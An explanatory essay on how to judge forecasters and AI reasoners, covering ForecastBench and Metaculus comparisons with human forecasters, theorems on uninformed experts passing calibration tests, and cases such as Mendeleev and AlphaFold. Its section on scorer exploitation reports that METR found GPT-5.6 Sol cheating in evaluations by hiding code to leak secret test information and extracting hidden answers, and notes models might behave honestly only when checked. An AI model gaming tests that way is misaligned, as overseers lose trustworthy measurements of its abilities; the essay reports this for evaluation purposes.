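ForecastBench is an ongoing test in which AI systems give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't have leaked into their training data. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and compares the systems with human superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, generated automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, taken from betting and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

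In January 2026 the superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) equates this lead with about a year of AI progress. Extrapolating the trend, it projects parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In tests for a difference in accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, built by Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A one-sided p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear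 41% of the time.

None of these p-values is low enough to suggest a difference in accuracy. But a test with too little data can give high p-values even when there is a difference. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that the intervals overlap substantially, that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

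Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, and was the first AI system to do so. The institute gives this result more weight than the 17 entries that ranked above the superforecasters on an early table of dataset questions. Language models are good at looking up large amounts of data and calculating base rates, which helps on dataset questions, but market questions often concern one-off events.

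There is little evidence about how well the humans forecast market questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters each forecast once, on 21 July 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that reanalyses the benchmark's public data, reports that 57 of their 90 market questions had settled by August 2026. On those 57, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market price's. Cassi's system scored 0.022 better than the market price, but on different questions.

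Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is about 0.005. The intervals in Dominus's post imply that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. A superforecaster lead of 0.020 would be larger than the gap that Bastani and colleagues equated with a year of progress on the overall score. If Cassi's results vary from question to question about as much as the superforecasters' do, each would have to answer roughly 3,000 market questions to confirm a lead of 0.005, and the 2024 round can never supply more than 90.

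### The objection to the human baseline

Within weeks, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. It added that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which earlier research found to be more accurate. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the institute's confirmation that the newer systems and the superforecasters answered no questions in common. He calls for a contest in which both sides have the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but anyone can check these points.

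The human forecasts date from 2024, but superforecasters have probably not become much better since then, except perhaps by using AI systems. The lack of common questions is a bigger problem than the age of the forecasts, because the newer questions may be easier or harder. For market questions, the institute adjusts for this by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question, so a forecaster gets credit only for doing better than the price. In simulations where the institute knew each forecaster's true skill, the ranking by adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

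Dominus found that the average forecaster makes up about a third of the difference on questions that are hard for the market, so the adjustment makes a forecaster given more of these questions look better than it should. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006. On market questions, then, the shortage of human forecasts is a bigger problem than forecasters answering different questions.

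A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark is unfair to AI because it compares a single system with the median forecast of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. "Superforecaster level" could mean the level of one superforecaster, the median of several working separately, or a team that debates its forecasts. Whether an AI system has reached it may depend on which one the judge means.

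The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published results by the start of December.

### The market price as a rival

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, recorded ten days before the forecasts are due. A system could therefore do well by copying that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it had seen. Other systems use prices openly. According to Bastani and colleagues, Cassi's earlier entry compared its forecast with the price and reconsidered when the two differed a lot, which improved its score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and at least one of them wrote that the current figure seemed about right.

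The market price is therefore the natural baseline. Dominus tested 527 entries against it, each with at least 50 settled market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because some entries will beat the market by luck. Two entries passed the test without it. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries could have been exactly as good as the market, and if they all were, about two would have passed the uncorrected test by chance.

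Dominus's post overstates the result by saying that the 442 did worse than the price they were shown. The test measures each entry against the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and had a better Brier score (0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older price). Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, or about three-quarters, did no better than a copy of that price would have.

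Only the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) and Cassi's system (p = 0.004) passed the uncorrected test. Dominus argues that both deserve an uncorrected test because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for doing well on market questions, so many of the same outcomes would be used both to select the system and to test it. A test on questions that settled after July would be fairer.

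The institute tests how much the price helps by running its own basic models on the same questions with and without it. On a scale from 0 to 100, where always answering 50% earns 50, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9, so the models were evidently moving away from it when they should have kept it.

The same scale can mislead a judge who compares scores from different dates. Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market price had not changed. The score fell because the scale includes the market's average error across the whole pool of questions, which rose by more than a third.

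Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test of how well an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system matched the market but, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters stayed at 100% before a cut in September 2025, when market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. Saying 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't. One such success is almost no evidence of skill, and the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year.

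A reasoner that only copies market prices can't make money betting against them, so betting profits are another way to measure skill beyond the market. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch bets on the site Kalshi when its system's forecast implies the price is wrong, and that its initial $100,000 had grown by 6% since June. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. People hear about that return because it is near the top of a very long list, so FutureSearch's modest gain may be the better evidence, if the firm publishes all its bets.

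### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus already runs something close to the contest Hatch wants. In its FutureEval tournaments, AI systems ("bots") and ten of the site's best forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions at about the same time. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts, so they cannot copy them. The Pros can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which largely meets the objection about teamwork. Hatch would still object that the Pros are not Superforecasters, whom Good Judgment selects through its own process.

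Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of all ten Pros. It chooses the bots by their scores on a separate set of questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

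| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was a quarter of one per cent. The figures up to spring come from Metaculus, and the summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The summer interval is an estimate from the reported p-value of 0.935, which means that two equal teams would show a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time, not that the teams are 93.5% likely to be equal.

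The improvement between 2025 and 2026 is far too large to be luck, but finer comparisons are uncertain. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the averages almost matched. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot that season, and four did so in summer. Adding weaker bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

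The same summer, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. About two weeks before the end, Telling the Future showed a bot called laertes in the lead with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621. Four humans beat every AI system in the other contest, but the people and questions were different, and the top places in such contests depend heavily on luck. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the scores of the top ten bots were too close together to show which was best. The three high places in the Cup may also be weaker evidence of skill than three independent successes would be, because AI systems tend to share their errors and presumably share some of their lucky guesses.

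Astral Codex Ten concludes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup. The evidence fits "equal" much better than "beat", though the margin of error is wide.

More outcomes would slowly narrow the margin. If the scores continue to vary as they did in spring, confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 shared questions. The spring tournament had 99, and Metaculus holds three tournaments a year, so collecting that many would take more than five years, by which time the bots would be different systems.

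## Rule out success without knowledge

If daily outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of a 1 every day is perfectly calibrated, because half the outcomes are 1s. But the forecaster has missed a pattern that most people would spot within a week. The forecasts have no discrimination and a Brier score of 0.25, while anyone who saw the pattern could get a perfect score of 0.

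This forecaster passes a calibration test because 50% happens to be the right frequency. A false expert is a reasoner that knows nothing about the subject and chooses its answers to pass the test. It can pass even though it can't know the right frequency in advance.

### How to be calibrated in ignorance

Take first a test that is weaker than calibration and only requires the average forecast to match the overall frequency of 1s. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple rule for passing it. The false expert keeps a running total of its forecasts minus the outcomes. It says 50% when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative and 0% when it is positive. On the alternating sequence, the rule works like this:

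| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0% | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 100% | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0% | 1 | −0.5 |

From the second day on, every forecast is completely certain and wrong. But the total stays within 0.5 of zero on this or any other sequence, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency.

A calibration test would catch this false expert, because a 1 occurs every time it forecasts 0%. In 1998, however, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can pass this test too. Whatever the sequence, the forecasts will almost surely be calibrated in the long run.

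The randomness is essential. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew the rule could produce a 1 whenever the forecast was below 50% and a 0 otherwise, and the forecasts would be badly wrong. When the forecaster randomizes, the opponent can't do this without knowing the result of each random draw in advance.

To choose its forecasts, the false expert can use only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and record how each has done. Suppose it has said 40% on 50 days, and 23 of them brought a 1, three more than expected. It has said 50% on 40 days, and 19 of them brought a 1, one fewer than expected. So 40% has been too low and 50% too high. The false expert now picks between them at random, saying 40% with probability one quarter and 50% with probability three quarters. A 1 would improve the record for 50% and worsen the record for 40%, while a 0 would do the opposite. With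 these odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whichever outcome occurs.

A suitable pair always exists, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low, so somewhere on the list the forecasts must switch from too low to too high. If a forecast has no error so far, the false expert uses that one. The errors then grow so slowly that any forecast it uses many times ends up close to the observed frequency, and a list with more closely spaced forecasts makes the match closer.

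The judge could also check calibration separately on odd and even days, which would expose the forecaster who always says 50%. But a false expert that knows about the extra checks can prepare for them too, as researchers have proved for several such extensions of the test.

### Why a harder test doesn't help

Alvaro Sandroni generalised the result in 2003, and Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, removed most of the remaining restrictions on the test. In their version, the judge announces a test, and the expert then hands over a theory that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. The judge must accept or reject the theory by a fixed deadline. Suppose a true expert, who knows and reports the real probabilities, would pass the test at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then a false expert can randomise its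 choice of theory so that it passes with a probability as close to 95% as it likes, whatever the outcomes turn out to be.

A false expert can pass some tests with a simple trick. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes a judge who accepts a theory if it gave the actual sequence a higher probability than a benchmark did. If the benchmark is a fair coin tossed once a day for ten days, each of the 1,024 possible sequences has a probability of 1/1,024. The false expert picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and raises each of the others to 1/1,023. The expert fails only if that sequence occurs, so it passes with a probability of 99.9%.

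For an arbitrary test, the proof uses a game between the false expert and an imaginary opponent who chooses the outcomes to make the expert fail.

1. Suppose the opponent has to reveal its plan first. The plan may be a single sequence or a random choice among sequences with stated odds. Either way, it gives every sequence a probability, so the plan is itself a theory.
2. The expert can hand in that theory. Since it is true, the test accepts it at least 95% of the time.
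3. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss and both can randomise, the minimax theorem implies that a player doesn't need to see the other's plan to secure the same result. In rock paper scissors, for example, someone who knows an opponent's odds can at least break even on average, and so can someone who doesn't, by playing each option a third of the time.
4. So there is one random way of choosing theories that passes almost 95% of the time against every plan, including every plan that consists of a single fixed sequence.

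Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, gives an example of a one-day test. A forecast of at least 50% passes if it rains, and a lower forecast passes if it doesn't. An expert who knows the chance of rain passes at least half the time, and exactly half the time when the chance is 50%. A false expert who tosses a coin to decide between a high and a low forecast passes half the time whether or not it rains, so neither expert can guarantee more than a 50% chance of passing.

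The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't give a quick way to find it. It assumes that the expert works alone, has unlimited computing power and can choose from a wide enough range of theories. It also assumes that the expert's random choices don't affect the outcomes. The judge has a deadline and considers only the worst case, regardless of how likely it is.

The false expert must also know the test or, if the judge will choose among several tests at random, the odds of each. Keeping those odds secret can help the judge. Olszewski and Sandroni give a two-day example with a very strict test, which may reject a true theory up to five times in eight. A false expert that correctly anticipates the judge can pass almost three times in eight, but a judge who correctly anticipates the false expert can limit its chance of passing to two in eight. A judge of an AI system can keep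 the questions and scoring method secret, though a system trained on many similar tests may guess them.

### Compare the reasoner with someone who knows

A judge can catch a forecaster who always says 50% by using a second forecaster for comparison. Suppose the second has noticed the alternating pattern and says 0% and 100% on the right days. The judge can then check only the days when the second says 100%. The outcome is 1 on all of those days, but the first forecaster said 50%, so the first forecaster fails.

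Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, call this check cross-calibration. If one forecaster says 40% and another says 30% on the same days, the frequency on those days can't match both. They prove that a true expert is almost sure to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. When a true expert is also being tested, a false one almost surely fails, unless the real process belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense. Such a set can still be likely to contain the real process, so the judge can't learn from this result how often a false expert would pass.

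Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein compare the probabilities that two experts gave to the sequence that occurred, assuming at least one expert is informed. This is like the imaginary bets described earlier, with the informed expert's probabilities as the baseline. An uninformed expert has at most a 1 in 20 chance of having given the actual sequence 20 times the probability the informed expert gave it.

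If nobody in the group is informed, the comparison is much less useful. Feinberg and Stewart propose a stricter test that two false experts can almost never both pass, but it also fails some true experts.

A judge can easily give several AI systems the same questions, but the systems often share mistakes. Where their forecasts agree, cross-calibration tests little more than ordinary calibration does. It is better to compare a system with skilled human forecasters or a market, though there will be few disagreements to examine if the system's forecasts stay close to the market price.

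### Rule out some theories in advance

The judge may already know enough to exclude most theories. For example, the judge may know that the chance of a 1 is either 90% every day or 10% every day. A few weeks of data will almost certainly show which is right, but a false expert has to guess at the start and will be wrong about half the time.

The method can also work with infinitely many theories. Suppose the judge knows the outcomes are tosses of a biased coin and requires the expert to state the chance of a 1 in advance. Pomatto's test compares the expert with an imaginary forecaster who starts by treating every bias as equally likely and updates after each toss. The expert passes if it gave the whole sequence a higher probability than the imaginary forecaster did. With 1,000 tosses, a true expert passes about 99% of the time. A false expert passes only if the frequency of 1s falls within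 about four percentage points of its guess, so no strategy can guarantee it more than about an 8% chance of passing.

The test stops working if the judge also permits theories that mix several biases. The false expert can then submit the imaginary forecaster's theory that every bias is equally likely. This theory is an honest statement of ignorance, but it is permitted, so a test that accepts it when it is true can't also reject everyone who submits it without knowledge. Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem applies to every set of theories that includes all mixtures of its members and satisfies a technical condition called compactness.

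With a biased coin, the judge can estimate the bias from the tosses without consulting an expert. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) reports a more general link between the conditions under which people can learn accurate probabilities from data and those under which they can discredit a false expert. The link has exceptions. In one of Olszewski and Sandroni's examples, the data alone would not reveal the true theory, but the judge can still test the expert by excluding only theories whose forecasts stay too close to 50%. The expert passes if its theory gave the actual sequence, say, 20 times the probability it would have under fair coin tosses.

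If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, any theory has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing this test. A false expert therefore cannot guarantee itself more than a 5% chance of passing on every sequence. The trick of declaring one sequence impossible fails here, because it raises the probability of the others by only a tenth of one per cent. A true expert who correctly gives a probability of 70% or 30% each day needs around 125 days to have a 95% chance of passing.

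The most practical way for a judge of an AI system to rule out success without knowledge is to give up on accepting every true theory and require the reasoner to beat a baseline by a clear margin. An expert who correctly says that a roulette wheel is fair will fail this test. A judge looking for useful forecasts can usually accept that, but should not conclude that everyone who fails is ignorant.

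### Start from what is likely

The one-day rain test looked useless because the judge considered only the worst case, a day with a 50% chance of rain. Silva instead assumes the judge considers every chance of rain from 0 to 100% equally likely. The true expert then passes 75% of the time on average, while the false expert still passes 50%. If the judge initially considers the two types equally likely, one failure raises the probability that the expert is false to two-thirds. (Silva's paper gives three-quarters, but the failure rates of 50% and 25% imply two-thirds.) Over 100 days, the true expert should pass about 75 times and the false one about 50, so the judge can almost always tell them apart.

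The conclusion is only as good as the starting assumption. If the chance of rain is between 45% and 55% every day, a true expert will pass little more than half the time, and the judge will probably mistake them for a false one. With AI systems, a judge can base the starting assumption on how well earlier systems and human experts did on similar questions, and check whether the verdict changes under other reasonable assumptions.

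Silva also shows how a person with no special gift could keep a reputation for having one indefinitely. In his example, each client of an oracle has a clue that is worthless alone but, combined with the previous client's clue, gives the right answer 75% of the time. The oracle collects and uses these clues, so no track record can distinguish the oracle from someone with a real gift who is right equally often. The advice is good, but it would be no better than chance if the clients stopped bringing clues. An AI service that draws on its users' information could depend on it in the same way, so a judge should also test the service without that information.

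### Make faking harder or less profitable

Since the minimax proof doesn't show how to find the winning strategy quickly, a judge might look for a test that takes too much computing to fake. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, credit Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra with such a test. Its usefulness for judging an AI system depends on how much computing the system has, which the judge may not know. An ordinary calibration test takes little computing to fake, because the method with the list of percentages needs only a small table and a random number each day.

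Another approach is to offer a contract that only a true expert should accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, describe one that pays an expert 250 to name which of two outcomes will not happen, and fines the expert 600 if it does. A false expert can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin, and expects to lose 50. A true expert who thinks the outcomes are about equally likely can spend 50 on a signal that is right 75% of the time, and expects to gain 50 after paying for it. If the true expert is already fairly sure of the outcome, the contract is profitable without the signal.

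A contract can attract real experts and deter false ones only if experts can buy more information. Otherwise, an expert who knows that the chances are exactly even is in the same position as a false one, so any contract that attracts the first will also attract the second. Whitmeyer and Zhang's main result also assumes that a false expert judges the contract by its worst case. A judge could offer such a contract to a company that sells AI forecasts, but an overconfident company might sign it anyway.

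### Ask about outcomes that may never happen

Most forecasters give one probability at a time and wait to see what happens. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that if the judge uses only those forecasts and the outcomes, a false expert can pass any test that rarely rejects a true theory, even with unlimited data. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proves a similar result for a very broad class of tests.

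A test can escape this result by also using predictions about events that have not yet happened and may never happen, such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after". Olszewski and Sandroni's nonmanipulable test requires the expert to supply the whole theory at the start. Each theory is assigned a set of infinite sequences to which it gives zero probability, and it fails if the actual outcomes fall in that set. The sets are chosen so that, however a false expert randomises, it will certainly fail on some sequences.

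But Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that a false expert is likely to meet one of those sequences. Their impossibility theorem also means that, for any deadline, a false expert has a strategy that will probably keep it from failing before then. So the judge might expose a false expert, but there is no useful limit on how long that could take.

A complete theory also contains more than a billion forecasts for just 30 days with two possible outcomes each day. A human expert couldn't write them all down, but a judge can save a fixed copy of an AI system and ask it about any imagined history. The answers are useful for the consistency checks described earlier, particularly those on conditional forecasts, but most can never be scored because the imagined histories will not happen.

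### When the reasoner exploits the scorer

The theorems concern a reasoner that can only submit answers. An AI system working on a computer may be able to interfere with the test or find the answers in its files. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time.

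METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counts as cheating any use of bugs in the test environment, or of methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests its program had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how the evaluators treated such attempts:

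| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding a hidden answer as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on how much cheating the evaluators detected, because both count any they missed as success.

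METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond other leading systems, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied. That is reasonable evidence, but OpenAI developed the model, and similar cheating could have affected the benchmark results. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the published summary. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

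A judge can repair the faulty tasks, run them again and publish the result under each treatment, so readers can see how much it depends on that choice. A later fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret, because the new model might cheat less, hide it better or behave honestly only where it expects a check. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and says it could become more worried if future models show much less of it. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

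## Weigh a single later confirmation

A judge often first hears of a reasoner because one of its surprising claims has come true. There may be no other settled claims to score, so the judge has to work out how much evidence that one success provides.

Imagine that reasoners come in only two kinds. A good one's bold claims prove true 90% of the time and a poor one's 10%. At the start, the judge gives this reasoner a 20% chance of being good, which means odds of 1 to 4. Then one of its bold claims comes true. By Bayes' rule, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two success rates:

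new odds = 1/4 × 90%/10% = 9/4

Odds of 9 to 4 are a probability of 69%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 such reasoners, 20 are good and 80 are poor. If each makes one bold claim, 18 of the good ones and 8 of the poor ones succeed, so 18 of the 26 that succeed, or 69%, are good.

The confirmation raises the chance that the reasoner's next bold claim is true from 26% to 65%. That is a large change for one result, but it leaves almost a one in three chance that the reasoner is poor. A failure would have cut the chance that the reasoner is good to under 3%, and a success followed by a failure would return that chance to where it started.

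The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. If only one reasoner in 100 is good, a confirmed claim raises the chance that this one is good to 8%. If half are good, it raises the chance to 90%. In science nobody knows the right starting figure. Barnes (2022) points out in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* that we lack information about how often proposed theories are true. For an AI system, the judge can again start from the record of earlier systems.

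### Hits picked after the event

Now suppose the reasoner made 20 bold claims, waited, and announced only one that had come true. A good reasoner will almost certainly have at least one success to announce, but a poor one also has an 88% chance of having one (1 − 0.9²⁰). The announcement therefore raises the chance that the reasoner is good only from 20% to 22%.

| Claims from which the hit was picked | Chance that the reasoner is good |
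|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 100 | 20% |

Seeing all 20 claims would settle whether the reasoner is good, since a good one typically gets 18 right and a poor one 2. But the judge often doesn't know whether the reasoner made one claim or picked the best of 20. If the two are equally likely, the announcement raises the chance that the reasoner is good to 33%.

Picking a successful reasoner from a crowd is different from picking one reasoner's successful claim. If 100 people make one bold claim each and a newspaper interviews only the 26 who were right, 18 of those 26 are still good reasoners. But the starting odds must then be based on everyone who tried. Among thousands of people betting on a market, very few may have skill, and the winner of a single long shot is probably just lucky.

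Three other defects weaken a confirmation in a similar way. Each row of the table changes one assumption in the original example, where a clean success gives 69%. The percentages in the middle column are invented.

| Question for the judge | What may have gone wrong | Chance that the reasoner is good |
|---|---|---|
| Was the claim dated? | There is a 30% chance that the reasoner already knew the answer | 39% |
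| Was it risky? | A poor reasoner would have been right 60% of the time | 27% |
| Is the list complete? | Someone picked the hit from 20 claims | 22% |
| Did someone independent confirm it? | The checker accepts 30% of false claims | 39% |

The first and last rows match because each defect gives a claim that would otherwise have failed a 30% chance of passing.

### Does it matter that the prediction came first?

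Philosophers disagree about the first question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. A theory accommodates evidence that was already known when someone constructed the theory.

The philosopher Patrick Maher gave perhaps the best argument for predictivism. One person correctly calls 99 coin tosses in advance, while another watches the same tosses and writes down the results. Both then say that the hundredth toss will be heads. Their lists are identical, yet almost anyone would rather bet with the first person. The second person has shown only an ability to copy, but the first must have some way of knowing how the coin will land, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹.

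The best argument on the other side is that some facts known before a theory support it extremely well. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for over half a century. His theory had no adjustable number that he could have set to produce the right drift. It would be odd to say that the drift would have been stronger evidence if astronomers had first measured it in 1916.

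John Worrall holds that whether a fact supports a theory depends on whether the theorist used that fact to build it. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten points, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, so if two of the points fix the line and it passes through the other eight, those eight support it, no matter when anyone measured them. This also explains the coin example, since the second person used the tosses to write the list. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence counts, and that Maher's position is best read as a less well formulated version of Worrall's.

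Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, report considerable disagreement and distinguish strong from weak predictivism. Roughly, strong predictivists think prediction matters in itself, while weak predictivists think it indicates something else that matters, such as a reliable method.

Worrall seems to be right about theories whose construction people can inspect. A judge usually can't inspect how an alien or an AI model reached its conclusion, and so can't tell which facts it used. A conclusion dated before the outcome is then the best available proof that the reasoner didn't use that outcome. A model trained only on text from before a known outcome could provide the same proof without the wait, if no later information leaked into its training data.

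### Mendeleev's elements, including the ones that don't exist

The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and chemical behaviour, and left gaps where the pattern seemed to require undiscovered elements. In 1871 he described three of them in detail. Chemists discovered all three within fifteen years.

| Mendeleev's name | Predicted atomic weight | Element found | Modern atomic weight |
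|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium | 68 | Gallium, 1875 | 69.7 |
| Eka-boron | 44 | Scandium, 1879 | 45.0 |
| Eka-silicon | 72 | Germanium, 1886 | 72.6 |

The method was partly simple interpolation. Eka-silicon belonged between silicon (atomic weight 28) and tin (118), and the average of those weights is 73. Mendeleev also predicted densities, compounds and chemical reactions, which made his claims much riskier. He said that eka-aluminium, now called gallium, would be about 5.9 times as dense as water. Its discoverer, Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, first measured 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a new measurement gave 5.9.

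These predictions were dated, risky and confirmed by chemists who had not set out to help him. But the usual story leaves out his failures. The historian of chemistry Eric Scerri has listed 18 elements that Mendeleev predicted at various times, and only about half of them exist. Early in the twentieth century, Mendeleev proposed two elements lighter than hydrogen, one of which was supposed to make up the ether, a substance that physicists then thought carried light. He also insisted that tellurium must weigh less than iodine because it comes first in the table, but it weighs slightly more.

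The two-kinds example doesn't fit Mendeleev, because someone who is right about half the time on claims this bold is neither of the two kinds. In that example, nine successes and nine failures would leave the odds where they started. It is more useful to look at where he failed. His three detailed predictions concerned gaps with well-studied neighbours, while several of the failures concerned the rare earths, where the table's pattern breaks down, or supposed elements lighter than hydrogen. Mendeleev had singled out the three himself in 1871, so nobody picked them afterwards to make his record look better.

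Philosophers on both sides of the prediction dispute cite Mendeleev's case. Maher pointed out that chemists became much more confident in the periodic table after the discovery of gallium and scandium. His critics reply that the Royal Society gave its Davy Medal in 1882 to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer jointly, although Meyer had made no comparable predictions. The medal citation praised their discovery of the periodic relations of the atomic weights and did not mention new elements. The table's success in organising more than sixty known elements was also evidence for it.

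### AlphaFold and the blind tests

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades biologists could determine most of these shapes only by slow laboratory work. Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested whether computers can predict them. Every two years the organisers publish the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not released, or will soon determine. Research groups submit predictions by a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results.

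This design deals with most of the problems in the earlier table. The deadline fixes the date of every prediction, the assessors don't choose the proteins or the winners, and a group can't hide a bad result on a protein it submitted a prediction for. In 2018 DeepMind's system AlphaFold came first. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest class. Scores of around 90 are roughly comparable to experimental results. One laboratory had tried for about ten years to work out a structure from its own X-ray data, and succeeded soon after seeing AlphaFold's prediction.

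A biologist using AlphaFold on a new protein needs to know whether that particular prediction is good, so AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score estimates how closely the predicted local structure will match experiment. Although it isn't a probability of being right, a judge can check it in a similar way. On average, predictions with higher scores are more accurate. When DeepMind published predictions for nearly all human proteins in 2021, about 36% of the amino acids scored above 90, the highest band. The rest included many in flexible stretches that may have no fixed shape.

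Later checks showed that these scores have limits. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predictions with X-ray data that had been interpreted without AlphaFold. Errors in the high-confidence parts were about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and around 10% of the high-confidence predictions had very substantial errors. They concluded that the predictions were valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them. A drug designer, for whom small errors in position can matter, should therefore be more cautious than a biologist who only wants to know the overall fold.

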